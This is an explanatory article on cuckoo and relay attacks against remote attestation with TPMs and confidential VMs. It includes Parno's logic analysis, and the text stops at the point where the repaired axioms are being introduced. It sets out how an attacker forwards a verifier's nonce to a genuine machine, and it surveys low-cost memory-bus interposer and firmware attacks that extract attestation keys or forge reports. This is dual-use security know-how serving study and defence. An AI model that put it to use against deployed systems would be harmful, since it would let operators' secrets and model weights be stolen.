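# Cuckoo and relay attacks on remote attestation

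## What does remote attestation prove, and what does it leave open?

Remote attestation lets a computer prove to a distant party, called the verifier, what hardware it has and what software it runs. A security chip in the computer, or a protected part of its processor, holds cryptographic hashes of the software the computer loaded and signs them with a private key that stays inside the hardware. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of software it trusts. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG Attestation Framework Part 1* defines attestation as a process that shows a device to be authentic, to have a known configuration and to run known software without unauthorised changes.

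Organisations use remote attestation to decide what another machine may do or receive. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), the general model that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in 2023, gives several examples. A bank's server might refuse transactions with a system that is not in a known good state, and a manufacturer might release a machine-learning model only to a device that passes attestation.

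In a cuckoo or relay attack, the machine communicating with the verifier obtains the signature and hashes from a different, genuine machine and presents them, unaltered, as its own. This is possible because of what the hardware signs.

### The TPM

A compromised program can always report that it is healthy. *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, a 2024 guide for the IETF by Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, calls this the "Lying Endpoint" problem. The guide covers routers, switches and firewalls, but its procedure is much the same on a laptop or a server. The procedure relies on a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that stores and signs measurements. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of a piece of software or configuration, a short value that changes if any bit of the original changes. The chip's specification, the Trusted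 Computing Group's *TPM 2.0 Library*, reached version 185 in March 2026.

The TPM keeps measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). A chip has between eight and twenty-four of these, each large enough for one hash. Software on the computer cannot write a value of its choice into a PCR. It can only *extend* the register with a new measurement m, whereupon the chip joins m to the old value, hashes the two together and stores the result:

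new value = H(old value ‖ m)

H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings. If a register starts at zero and receives a boot loader's measurement b, then an operating system kernel's measurement k, it ends at H(H(0 ‖ b) ‖ k). The reverse order would give a different value. Later extensions cannot restore an earlier value, so a malicious program cannot erase its own trace if the computer measured the program before starting it.

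Measured boot means measuring each piece of code before it runs. The firmware measures the boot loader and then starts it, the loader does the same with the kernel, and the kernel may also measure ordinary programs. Nothing runs before the first piece of code to measure it, so verifiers have to trust it. Fedorkow and colleagues point out that neither the TPM nor its supplier can guarantee that the first code is sound.

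A single register may combine thousands of measurements into one hash, and they can't be recovered from it, so the computer also keeps an event log that lists them individually. The log is unsigned, but the verifier can check it by recomputing the chain of hashes from its entries and comparing the result with the signed register value. For firmware, which loads the same parts in the same order each time, one known-good register value is often enough. Operating systems start programs in varying order, so the verifier has to go through the log entry by entry.

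The signature involves two keys. Each TPM has a unique endorsement key pair, and the manufacturer signs an endorsement certificate stating that the public key belongs to a genuine TPM. In *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform*, the 2008 paper that named the cuckoo attack, Parno points out that this certificate guarantees only that the key belongs to some TPM and doesn't identify which one.

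For reasons of privacy the endorsement key usually stays out of the exchange with the verifier, since a permanent key in every exchange would let verifiers track the machine. The TPM generates a separate attestation key and signs evidence with that. To have the new key certified, the owner turns to a certificate authority, which encrypts a challenge in such a way that only a TPM holding both keys can recover it. A correct answer convinces the authority that the attestation key resides in a genuine TPM, and it issues a certificate to that effect. The attestation key thus inherits its standing from the endorsement certificate, along with the certificate's vagueness about which chip is involved. (Makers of network equipment, who worry less about tracking, can install the attestation key at the factory and put the serial number in its certificate.)

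The chip will not use an attestation key to sign outside data that has the form of a TPM statement, so malware cannot get a signature on an invented list of register values. The key instead signs a *quote*, which contains the current register values and a nonce, a random number that the verifier chose for this one exchange.

### Confidential virtual machines

A TPM's attestation covers a whole computer, from the firmware up. Someone who rents a cloud virtual machine (VM) has a different problem, because the provider controls both the firmware and the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical computer among many virtual ones. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that isolates code and data from the rest of the machine and can attest to them. A VM that runs inside a TEE is called a confidential VM. Intel's version, TDX, and AMD's, SEV-SNP, both encrypt the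 VM's memory and shield it from the hypervisor.

The evidence is broadly similar to a TPM quote. When the virtual machine starts, the hardware measures its initial contents and includes the result in the evidence. Intel calls this launch measurement MRTD, and AMD calls it the launch digest. TDX adds four runtime registers, which software inside the virtual machine can extend as it loads further components, much like PCRs. SEV-SNP has no equivalent (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025, *Proof of Cloud*), so its own measurement covers only the launch.

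The attested software can write any value to the *report data* field, which has no counterpart among the PCRs. On TDX, the field holds 64 bytes, enough for a nonce or the hash of a public key. The signature covers this field, but the processor does not interpret its contents. A verifier who finds the hash of a key there learns that the software inside that TEE supplied it, and has to judge from the measurements whether to trust that software.

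Rezabek and colleagues also trace how trust in a TDX quote leads back to Intel. A small Intel program, the quoting enclave, runs in its own TEE on the same machine and generates the attestation key. Another Intel enclave checks the quoting enclave and signs the attestation key with a key it derives from secrets in the processor. Intel issues a certificate for that processor-specific key. A verifier who holds Intel's root certificate can follow the chain from the quote to the attestation key, then to the processor's key and finally to Intel. On SEV-SNP, a corresponding chain ends at AMD. In both cases the chain leads to the processor's manufacturer, which need have no connection with the machine's current owner or the building it stands in.

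### Roles and channels

Birkholz and colleagues name the parties in such an exchange, and later work has largely adopted these terms. The right-hand column uses the release of a model to a confidential VM as an example.

| Role | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The confidential VM |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues an attestation result | An attestation service |
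| Relying party | Acts on the result | The server that holds the model |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's hardware | Intel or AMD |
| Reference value provider | Supplies the hashes of acceptable software | The publisher of the VM's software |

The attester can send its evidence to the verifier, receive a signed result and show that result to relying parties, as a citizen shows a passport. Alternatively, it sends the evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to the verifier for a background check. Often one server is both verifier and relying party, and it is simplest to call that server the verifier.

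Birkholz and colleagues require evidence to be securely associated with the environment it describes, so that nobody can trick a verifier into accepting claims from a different and perhaps more trustworthy one. A cuckoo attack violates this requirement. Their document describes an architecture and leaves the method of meeting the requirement to individual protocols.

Evidence commonly travels over Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind web addresses that begin with "https". The two ends exchange fresh public values, from which each computes the same secret without sending it. The server presents a certificate, in which an authority that the client trusts ties the server's name to a public key. It also provides a signature to prove that it holds the matching private key. Both sides then encrypt their traffic with keys derived from the shared secret. These steps give the client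 a private connection to a holder of that private key, but no information about the software at the other end, which attestation has to supply.

### An honest run

Suppose a verifier V needs to check what a machine A is running before sending it a secret. A is honest and contains a TPM. V and A are already connected, and A has booted normally, so the TPM's registers hold the values p.

1. **Challenge (V to A).** V picks a random nonce n and sends it. A TPM accepts nonces of up to 20 or 32 bytes, depending on its version.
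2. **Signing (inside A).** Software on A passes n to the TPM. The chip reads p from its registers and signs n and p together with its private attestation key. The result is the signature s.
3. **Evidence (A to V).** A sends n, p and s, with the certificate for the attestation key and the event log.
4. **Appraisal (at V).** V follows the certificate to a manufacturer it trusts and verifies s with the public key in it. It checks that the nonce is its own n, that the log reproduces p, that the entries match its reference values and that the answer has not taken too long.
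5. **Release (V to A).** V sends the secret over the connection.

The exchange has the same structure for a confidential VM. The launch measurement and any runtime registers replace p, the software puts n into the report data, and the certificate chain leads to Intel or AMD.

These checks detect several attacks. If A had loaded a modified kernel, p would have differed from the reference values. If software on A had replaced p with the reference values before sending it, s would have failed to verify. Evidence recorded in an earlier session would have contained an old nonce.

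However, the TPM is a component inside A with no network connection of its own, so in step 2 ordinary software on A carries n to it and brings s back. V communicates with the TPM only through that software, which is what V is trying to assess.

### What V may conclude

If every check passes, V may conclude that some genuine chip signed p after V chose n. V can infer the order because n is unpredictable, so nobody could have signed it before V chose it. To conclude that the chip is genuine, V relies on the manufacturer's certificate and assumes that the private key is still confined to the chip. That assumption may not hold against physical attacks, because TPM makers designed the chip to withstand only software attacks, partly to keep it cheap. Parno concludes that nobody should trust a TPM in an adversary's physical possession.

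The nonce shows that the signature is recent but gives little information about the age of the measurements. A router that started in March and answers a challenge in June reports what it loaded in March. If an intruder took over the running kernel in April without loading anything that the router measures, p does not change. Fedorkow and colleagues therefore aim to show that the software was authentic when the device started, and leave continuous inspection of running memory to other research.

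### What V may not conclude

V cannot conclude that the chip that signed p is in A. Let B be a second machine of the same make, with the same software and therefore the same p. If B's TPM signed n, the result would pass every check in step 4, as long as it arrived in time, because the certificate would lead to the same manufacturer, the nonce would be fresh and the measurements would be right. Nothing in n, p or s refers to the connection over which V sent its challenge. V knows that it is connected to A and that a genuine chip has answered, but it has no evidence that the chip is A's. Fedorkow and colleagues point out that proof that a device loaded certain software is of little value without proof of which device it was.

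V also does not learn where the chip is. According to Rezabek and colleagues, attestation on TDX and SEV-SNP certifies what code is running but not where it runs. A server in a guarded data centre and the same model in the operator's garage produce evidence of the same form. Location matters because Intel and AMD both exclude active hardware tampering, such as inserting a device on the memory bus, from the attacks they undertake to resist, and researchers have carried out such attacks for less than $1,000. A customer of an online bank or an AI service can receive a valid report and still not know whether the operator could tamper with the hardware in this way.

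### What is at stake in the release

In confidential computing, a successful verification normally leads to a disclosure. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) notes that a client can then hand secrets or sensitive workloads to the TEE. An error by V could therefore send them to the wrong recipient.

In Parno's example, a user named Alice wants to know whether a computer is safe before she types anything secret into it. If the evidence that it is safe came from another machine, malware on the computer in front of her can capture her password as she types it. She can change the password once she finds out, but if she typed a decryption key, the attacker can also use it to decrypt any encrypted copies collected earlier.

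Model weights are even harder to recover, because a copy keeps working whatever the developer does afterwards. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer whose server releases a model, or the key to an encrypted copy already on the device, once the device passes attestation. The manufacturer may want to hide the model from the customer too, who has the device on the premises, decides what it connects to, and can buy a second one.

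## How does a cuckoo attack work, and what must the attacker control?

Suppose malware now runs on A, the machine V wants to check, and A measured the malware when it loaded. The registers in A's TPM would reveal the malware. The attacker also has access to a second machine, M, which has a genuine TPM, the software V expects and clean register values p. A is the *presenting machine*, which gives the evidence to V, and M is the *responding machine*, whose TPM produces it.

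1. **Challenge (V to A).** V picks a random nonce n and sends it to A, as in the honest run.
2. **Forwarding (A to M).** The malware keeps n away from A's own TPM and sends it over the network to M.
3. **Signing (inside M).** Software on M passes n to M's TPM. The chip signs n and p together, which gives the signature s.
4. **Evidence (M to A to V).** M returns n, p and s, with its certificate and event log. A passes everything on to V unaltered.
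5. **Appraisal (at V).** V makes the same checks as before, and they all succeed.
6. **Release (V to A).** V sends the secret over its connection to A, where the malware reads it.

The certificate, signature and nonce all pass V's checks because M's genuine TPM signed V's own nonce and nobody altered the result. The log reproduces p because both come from M, and its entries match V's reference values because M did load that software. Relaying the request to M adds a network round trip, but V's time limit has to allow for slow chips and slow connections anyway. Everything V has verified is true of M, but V wrongly attributes it to A.

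A's own TPM works properly throughout, and it would sign the malware's measurement if the challenge reached it.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker must control the software on A that carries messages between V and the chip, but he doesn't need to touch the hardware. Parno assumes that the user can vouch for the physical integrity of her own computer. The attack still works because malware that arrived over the internet can do all the forwarding. If the attacker owns A, like the customer who wants to copy a manufacturer's model, he can install the forwarding program himself.

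The attacker also needs a machine whose evidence V will accept. He can often buy or rent one of the right model and install the software V trusts, if he can get a copy. He has more models to choose from if V accepts many. He may not need his own machine if he can find a server that produces evidence for anyone who sends it a nonce. The chip in such a server works correctly, but, as *On the Root of Trust Identification Problem* (2020) points out, it cannot detect that somebody is using it to fool a verifier.

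A TPM does not observe the software it reports on. It extends its registers with whatever measurements it receives, so an attacker who possesses a TPM and controls it from the moment it resets can send it the measurements of trusted software in the right order without ever loading that software. *SGXIO* (2017), a design for protecting keyboard and screen traffic from a compromised operating system, has a small protected program check the hypervisor through a TPM. The paper warns that an attacker could divert the program's requests to his own TPM, which he can "feed" until it yields a valid quote.

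The same exchange works for confidential VMs. V asks for a TDX quote with n in the report data, and A forwards the request to a confidential VM on M and returns a quote whose certificate chain leads to Intel. A doesn't need a TEE. Rezabek and colleagues call this kind of relay the primary threat in their analysis of how an operator could deceive a customer about a confidential VM's location.

Ordinary software can also relay messages between two trusted parts of a single system. The *PRA-TLS* protocol (2026) lets a program inside a TEE check the client application it serves, but the program can reach the machine's attestation service only through that application. A malicious client could therefore forward the request to another machine that has a legitimate attestation service and the expected software, then return the answer.

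### The name and the earlier descriptions

Parno presented the attack under its present name at a workshop in San Jose in July 2008. A cuckoo replaces another bird's egg with its own, and the other bird feeds the chick as its own. Similarly, the adversary substitutes his TPM for the user's, and she trusts it as hers. In Parno's scenario, the user stands in front of a computer and wants to verify that particular machine with a handheld device, such as a phone or a small USB device.

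Three months earlier, Garriss, Cáceres and colleagues (2008) had described much the same problem for rented computers in internet cafés, in *Trustworthy and Personalized Computing on Public Kiosks*. The user checks the kiosk with her phone over a wireless link, with little evidence of which device is at the other end. They called this a "kiosk-in-the-middle attack". Their remedy was to put a hash of the certificate for the TPM's attestation key in a barcode on the kiosk's case, and have the user photograph the barcode before she starts. Parno credits them with noticing the cuckoo attack, "though not by that name".

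Sailer and colleagues discussed masquerading even earlier, in *Integrity Challenge Mechanism* (2004). Their challenge protocol for Linux machines with TPMs closely resembles the honest run. They remark that a verifier can detect a masquerade by comparing the machine's identity with the one in the attestation key's certificate. That works if the certificate names a particular machine and the verifier knows which machine to expect. Parno objected that systems of the time assumed the verifier had somehow obtained the right public key.

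In November 2006, Stumpf, Tafreschi and colleagues described network masquerading attacks on remote attestation in *A Robust Integrity Reporting Protocol for Remote Attestation*, almost two years before the cuckoo attack was named. They explained that the attacks were possible because attestation provides no way to set up a secure channel, and they presented a protocol to prevent them.

However, a secure channel does not solve the problem for Parno's user. Her phone could have a private connection that ends inside M while she types her password on A. *Misbinding Attacks on Secure Device Pairing and Bootstrapping* (2019) credits Parno with first pointing out that a user may verify that she is communicating with a genuine chip and good software without being certain that the chip is in the device she is touching.

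Relaying an honest party's answers is older than trusted computing. In the chess grandmaster problem, a beginner plays two grandmasters by post, one as White and one as Black, and copies each one's moves into the other game. He cannot lose both games, and each grandmaster thinks the beginner is a strong player. In mafia fraud, the criminal version, a dishonest card terminal passes an honest cardholder's answers to an accomplice, who uses them at a door or till elsewhere. Parno describes the common pattern as an adversary acting as a prover to one honest party and a verifier to another. A plays both roles when it answers V's challenge and puts that challenge to M.

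### Three forms of the attack

In Parno's definition, the adversary physically controls the responding machine. Later authors also use the name when the responding chip is honest and intact. The difference matters when V encrypts its secret to an *attested key*, a public key included in the evidence's report data whose matching private key stays inside the TEE. A then receives only ciphertext, and the secret's safety depends on the state of M.

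In the first form, **the honest responder**, M is intact and only answers a challenge. V then trusts A as it would trust M, so it may send A a password that A can read, admit A to a network or believe A's results. But a secret that V encrypts to the attested key stays safe, because only the trusted software on M can decrypt it.

The software on M must meet two conditions: it must not pass the decrypted secret on to A, and it must put only its own keys into the report data. If it copied in any bytes a caller supplied, A could supply the hash of a key that the attacker had generated, and M would attest to that key. Even when both conditions hold, the secret goes to a machine V did not choose, and diversion attacks exploit this.

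In **Form 2, the broken responder**, M belongs to the attacker, who has defeated its protection, usually by opening the hardware. The chip still signs, but the attacker can read what M is supposed to protect and, in some cases, change the measurements before the chip signs them. The attacker can get V's secret even if V encrypts it to the attested key, by reading either the private key or the decrypted secret in M's memory. Parno reached the same conclusion for secrets encrypted to the attacker's TPM.

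**Form 3: the extracted key.** The attacker has copied M's attestation key, or a key above it in the certificate chain. In Parno's description of this attack on a TPM, the attacker gives the malware on A the private key, the TPM's certificate and a list of trusted register values, which let it imitate the chip perfectly. The malware signs V's nonce locally, so disconnecting A from the network does not stop the attack. The attacker can copy the key to any number of machines and report any measurements he chooses. He can also read any secret encrypted to the attested key, because he generated that key.

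| | Form 1: honest responder | Form 2: broken responder | Form 3: extracted key |
|---|---|---|---|
| State of M | Intact | Attacker can read its protected data | Attacker has its key and no longer needs the machine |
| Live link from A to M | Needed | Needed, unless A and M are the same machine | Not needed |
| Measurements the attacker can present | Those that M's chip recorded | The same, or false ones if he can alter the record | Any |
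| Secret sent over the connection to A | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Secret encrypted to the attested key | Safe if M's software keeps it | Lost | Lost |

An attacker will use the easiest form of the attack that works. A second machine and a forwarding program are enough if the verifier sends its secret straight over the connection. If the verifier instead encrypts the secret to the attested key, the attacker has to compromise a machine or extract a key, which many operators of TEE services until recently considered too expensive to be a concern.

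### Breaking the responder by physical access

Modern server TEEs encrypt the virtual machines' memory, so somebody who taps the wires between the processor and a memory module sees only ciphertext. Chuang, Seto and colleagues explain in *TEE.fail* that the makers weakened this protection to make it work for large servers. Intel's earlier design for client computers covered 512 MB of memory. The server design covers up to 1 TB, but it encrypts deterministically, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. Someone watching the wires can recognise repeated values and use them to infer the data. The server design also has no protection against replay, so the processor cannot tell whether encrypted memory is current or an old copy.

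An attacker exploits these gaps by inserting an *interposer*, a small circuit board, between the processor and a memory module. Earlier work put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, but four attacks published since September 2025 have each cost far less.

Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed **WireTap**, an attack on SGX in servers with the older DDR4 memory, on September 30, 2025. SGX is an Intel TEE that protects single programs, whereas TDX protects whole virtual machines. According to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, the attack requires physical access to the server and second-hand electronics worth less than $1,000. The attacker obtains the machine's attestation key, so this is an attack of form 3.

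*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, reports that the extraction took under 45 minutes and that Intel's verification library accepted the forged quotes. The researchers tried the quotes on four blockchain networks, including Secret Network. They joined Secret Network's test network with a forged attestation and received the consensus seed, a secret that the network gives only to nodes whose attestation it accepts. This carried out the release step of the cuckoo attack against working software.

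**Battering RAM**, which a team from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham published at about the same time, also targets DDR4. KU Leuven says the hardware costs less than 50 euros and that limited physical access to the server's motherboard is enough. The interposer behaves normally at first, but later it silently redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, letting him corrupt or replay encrypted memory (The Hacker News, 2025). The attack works on both SGX and AMD's SEV-SNP, and the team extracted sensitive data from protected servers, which makes them broken responders.

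For a few weeks, newer hardware seemed safe from the two attacks. On October 22, 2025, the test equipment maker Keysight (2025) noted that the attacks did not directly apply to servers with DDR5 memory or to TDX. Neither team had been able to test TDX, because their interposers supported only DDR4.

Six days later, the WireTap researchers published **TEE.fail**, an attack on DDR5 memory. It again costs under $1,000 and requires physical access, and it takes about 15 minutes, according to the Ritual developer's essay. On Intel servers, Chuang and colleagues extracted the processor-specific key that certifies attestation keys. With it they could certify their own attestation keys and sign any SGX or TDX report on a computer with no TEE protection. The machines they took the keys from had the status "UpToDate", the best that Intel's verification can return. One of their forged TDX quotes contained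 nonsensical measurements and still verified at that level.

They then tested the consequences on BuilderNet, a system that uses TDX to assemble blocks for the Ethereum blockchain. A malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. The forged quotes also helped them pass attestation for an NVIDIA GPU in another computer.

The result on AMD's Zen 5 processors was narrower. Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from the OpenSSL cryptographic library while it ran inside a confidential VM. The attack worked despite a newer AMD feature that hides the VM's ciphertext from the hypervisor, because that feature does not protect against someone on the memory bus. This is a form 2 result, since the attacker reads what the machine protects but does not obtain the chip's attestation key. In a similar form 2 attack on Intel hardware,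 the team read one node's private key out of Secret Network's protected program and used it to obtain the master key of the whole network, without needing to forge any evidence.

The interposers in WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory traffic. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presented a DDR5 interposer that drops selected writes to memory, so the processor keeps using old contents that the attacker prepared. The parts cost $159. Someone needs brief access to the server once to install the board, and the rest of the attack runs in software. *DDRop* lists people who could get such access, including data-centre technicians, anyone who handles the server in transit and authorities with a legal order.

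DDRop affects TDX, SGX and SEV-SNP, but the strongest results are on TDX. In the first of these, the researchers switched a victim's confidential VM into debug mode, copied its memory in readable form and restored the original data. The victim's attestation status did not change. Each attempt had a 50 per cent chance of setting the debug flag. This attack works only in TDX's default memory-protection mode, not in the stronger, optional cryptographic integrity mode.

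In the second, the attacker starts a backdoored confidential VM and overwrites its launch measurement with that of a legitimate workload. When the VM requests a report, the genuine TDX firmware issues a valid one that contains the false measurement. Cryptographic integrity does not prevent this. The attacker can run the backdoored VM on the machine V is connected to, so that A and M are the same and nothing has to be forwarded. V would then identify the machine correctly but be mistaken about the software running on it.

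### Breaking it without opening the case

*Mior* (2026), an attack on SEV-SNP by researchers at ETH Zurich, needs no interposer. The attacker controls the hypervisor and the BIOS (the firmware that starts the server) and uses an attached device such as a graphics card. A cloud provider already has all three. While SEV-SNP starts up, the attack prevents the chip from initialising part of the table that records who may use each page of memory. Start-up finishes without an error, and the hypervisor can then rewrite the protections.

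The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two tests. In the first, the team enabled debugging on a confidential VM that had it disabled, then read and wrote the VM's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In the second, they copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious VM, so the chip signed reports describing the harmless image. Both are form 2 results. The team tested only one processor, the Zen 5 EPYC 9135, but considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 potentially affected.

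Researchers have also extracted AMD's attestation secrets through software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports the recovery of a root seed from EPYC Milan (Zen 3) processors. The chip derives its attestation keys from this seed, so anyone who has it can mount an attack of form 3 without an interposer. SEV-SNP reports include the chip's firmware version, and a common response to a fixed flaw is to refuse reports with older versions. An attacker with the seed can get around this by signing a report that lists a current version.

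| Attack | Platform | Physical access | Cost | What the researchers obtained | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX with DDR4 | Yes | Under $1,000 | Attestation key | 3 |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 | Yes, limited | Under €50 | Protected data; corrupted or replayed memory | 2 |
| TEE.fail (2025), Intel | SGX and TDX with DDR5 | Yes | Under $1,000 | The key that certifies attestation keys | 3 |
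| TEE.fail (2025), AMD | SEV-SNP on Zen 5 with DDR5 | Yes | Under $1,000 | Signing keys from inside a confidential VM | 2 |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel TDX and SGX, AMD SEV-SNP, with DDR5 | Yes, briefly and once | $159 in parts | On TDX, a victim's memory and valid reports with a false measurement | 2 |
| Mior (2026) | AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5 | No | An attached device such as a graphics card | A victim's memory and valid reports with a false measurement | 2 |

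### What "out of scope" means for a verifier

Intel and AMD have continued to treat hardware tampering as out of scope since the interposer attacks appeared. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) acknowledges that the method extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6, but says this does not change the company's earlier position that WireTap and Battering RAM are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigation because such attacks are out of scope. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it cannot change the memory encryption of current chips with a microcode update, so the researchers expect the attacks to remain viable for the foreseeable future.

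AMD has treated Mior differently. The researchers stress that they stayed within AMD's threat model, in which the BIOS is untrusted. According to The Hacker News, AMD lists corrected SEV firmware and planned to give server makers the platform firmware for Mior in December 2026. Customers get the update from their server's maker.

The vendors' position is reasonable for a company that rents confidential VMs from a large cloud provider and knows that it is connected to them, because an outsider would have to get past the data centre's guards to attach anything to the server. But in a cuckoo attack the attacker chooses which machine responds. He needs physical access to some genuine server of a kind V accepts, which he can get by buying one, and he doesn't need physical access to the victim's machine.

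One such server may be enough for many attacks. Keysight explains that each SGX machine has its own attestation key, so a leak compromises the identity of only one processor. But a verifier cannot tell whether a quote was signed with a stolen key. As long as V accepts any processor with a valid certificate and nobody has revoked the compromised processor's certificate, the attacker can use the stolen key against every service that V runs.

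## Why do signed measurements and fresh nonces not prevent it?

Suppose a TPM, T, is in A, and A is healthy. V sends its nonce n and receives the register values p, T's signature s, T's certificate and an event log that reproduces p. Now suppose instead that T is in M, and malware on A forwards V's messages to it. If V sends the same nonce, every bit it receives can be the same as before.

V's tests give the same result for the same input, so if V accepts the healthy A, it also accepts the infected one. A stricter test cannot help, because any test that rejects the infected machine's messages also rejects the healthy machine's. This holds even if nobody breaks the signature scheme, the hash function or the chip, as long as V does not already know which TPM belongs in A and does not use the extra time that the relay takes.

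### What each check contributes

The signature shows that a genuine chip produced the quote and that nobody has altered it since. A relay forwards the quote unchanged, so the signature stays valid. Fedorkow and colleagues point out that keeping the private keys safe is not enough, because the verifier must also establish which keys belong to the device it is checking.

*Applying recent secure element relay attack scenarios to the real world* (2012) reaches a similar conclusion about contactless payment. It describes a relay as a simple extension of the card's radio range. The devices that carry messages between the card and the till do not need to interpret them, so cryptography in the payment application cannot prevent the attack.

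The measurements are accurate, but they describe M. Requesting more of them gives V a more detailed description of M, and if V repeats the check, A can forward each new challenge. Measurements can still expose a relay if the attacker is careless. Rezabek and colleagues consider a verifier that compares a confidential VM's report with a TPM quote from its host. An attacker who runs the VM locally and forwards only the TPM requests will usually be caught, because the remote machine's registers do not match the VM's. To avoid detection, he has to make the values on the two machines agree.

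The nonce lets a verifier reject old answers, as a recent flaw in Project Veraison's open-source reference verifier illustrates. Sokolov (2026), in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes*, found that the code for one type of TPM evidence checked the signature and the register values but never compared the nonce in the quote with the one the verifier had sent. A quote from an earlier session therefore received the verdict "affirming". After Sokolov added the comparison, the same replayed quote received "contraindicated".

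The corrected verifier would still accept a relayed quote, because M's TPM signs the current session's nonce. *PRA-TLS* therefore treats replay and relay as separate threats. It requires evidence both to answer the current request and to come from the intended machine and client application. A relayed quote meets the first requirement but fails the second because it comes from the wrong machine.

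Salowey and Hanna (2012), in *The Network Endpoint Assessment (NEA) Asokan Attack Analysis*, describe the same gap in the checks that a server makes before it lets a computer onto a network. They consider computers with a well-protected component that reports on their software, and they require its messages to be protected against alteration, replay and false claims of origin. An attacker who wants to connect an infected computer can still use his own server to send the network's challenge to a clean computer, then have the infected computer pass on the clean one's answer. The attack is named after Asokan, who described similar forwarding of login messages in a 2002 paper with Niemi and Nyberg.

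A valid TLS certificate for A does not prevent the attack either. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) points out that a valid TLS identity and valid evidence are not enough if they belong to different endpoints.

### The attack in predicate logic

Parno wrote the problem in predicate logic to find the exact step that fails. A predicate is a statement about one or more things, such as On(t, c) for "TPM t is in computer c". The symbol ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and → means "implies". The model has seven predicates, where p is a person, c is a computer and t is a TPM.

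| Predicate | Meaning |
|---|---|
| TrustedPerson(p) | p is someone the user trusts |
| PhysSecure(c) | c is safe from physical attack |
| SaysSecure(p, c) | p vouches for the physical security of c |
| TrustedC(c) | The user can trust c |
| TrustedT(t) | The user can trust t |
| On(t, c) | t is inside c |
| CompSaysOn(c, t) | c reports that it contains t |

Six axioms connect them, and they apply to every person p, TPM t and computer c.

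| Axiom | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | TrustedPerson(p) ∧ SaysSecure(p, c) → PhysSecure(c) | A trusted person can vouch for a computer's physical security |
| 2 | On(t, c) ∧ ¬PhysSecure(c) → ¬TrustedT(t) | A TPM in a physically insecure computer is not trusted |
| 3 | On(t, c) ∧ PhysSecure(c) → TrustedT(t) | A TPM in a physically secure computer is trusted |
| 4 | On(t, c) ∧ TrustedT(t) → TrustedC(c) | A computer with a trusted TPM is trusted |
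| 5 | On(t, c) ∧ ¬TrustedT(t) → ¬TrustedC(c) | A computer with an untrusted TPM is not trusted |
| 6 | CompSaysOn(c, t) → On(t, c) | If a computer reports that it contains a TPM, it does |

A trusted TPM makes a computer trustworthy only if its quote also lists good software, which Axiom 4 takes for granted. Axiom 6 covers the practical case where the user does not have the public key of the TPM in front of her and has to rely on the computer to identify its own TPM.

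In the scenario, Alice wants to check her computer A, while the attacker has M, which contains T. (Parno calls Alice's computer C.) This gives five assumptions:

1. TrustedPerson(Alice): Alice trusts herself.
2. SaysSecure(Alice, A): she says that A is physically secure.
3. On(T, M): T is in the attacker's machine.
4. ¬PhysSecure(M): that machine is not physically secure.
5. CompSaysOn(A, T): malware makes A report that it contains T.

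The contradiction takes twelve lines.

| Line | Statement | Follows from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | TrustedPerson(Alice) | Assumption 1 |
| 2 | SaysSecure(Alice, A) | Assumption 2 |
| 3 | PhysSecure(A) | Axiom 1 with lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | CompSaysOn(A, T) | Assumption 5 |
| 5 | On(T, A) | Axiom 6 with line 4 |
| 6 | TrustedT(T) | Axiom 3 with lines 3 and 5 |
| 7 | TrustedC(A) | Axiom 4 with lines 5 and 6 |
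| 8 | On(T, M) | Assumption 3 |
| 9 | ¬PhysSecure(M) | Assumption 4 |
| 10 | ¬TrustedT(T) | Axiom 2 with lines 8 and 9 |
| 11 | ¬TrustedC(A) | Axiom 5 with lines 5 and 10 |
| 12 | Contradiction | Lines 7 and 11 |

Lines 5 and 8 place the same chip in two computers. Line 8 is true, but line 5, which comes from applying axiom 6 to a report by malware, is false. Both conclusions about A depend on line 5. Even line 11, which happens to be true, follows only because line 5 places the attacker's chip in Alice's computer.

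Parno takes the contradiction to mean that Alice cannot decide whether to trust A. Her position is worse than that, because she does not know assumptions 3 and 4. From what she does know, she can derive lines 1 to 7 and concludes that A is trustworthy. If M is an honest responder and physically secure, assumption 4 is false, so the contradiction disappears even for someone who knows everything about M. Line 7 can still be derived, though, and A still runs malware.

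One way to remove the contradiction would be to drop assumption 5 by first removing the malware from A. This is circular, since Alice wanted to use the TPM to find out whether A had any malware. Parno regards axioms 1 to 5 as fundamental to the problem, which leaves axiom 6. Deleting it altogether would leave no way to conclude that any computer contains any TPM, so it needs a better condition. There are two repaired versions:

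HwSaysOn(t, c) → On(t, c)

TrustedPerson(p) ∧ PersonSaysOn(p, t, c) → On(t, c)

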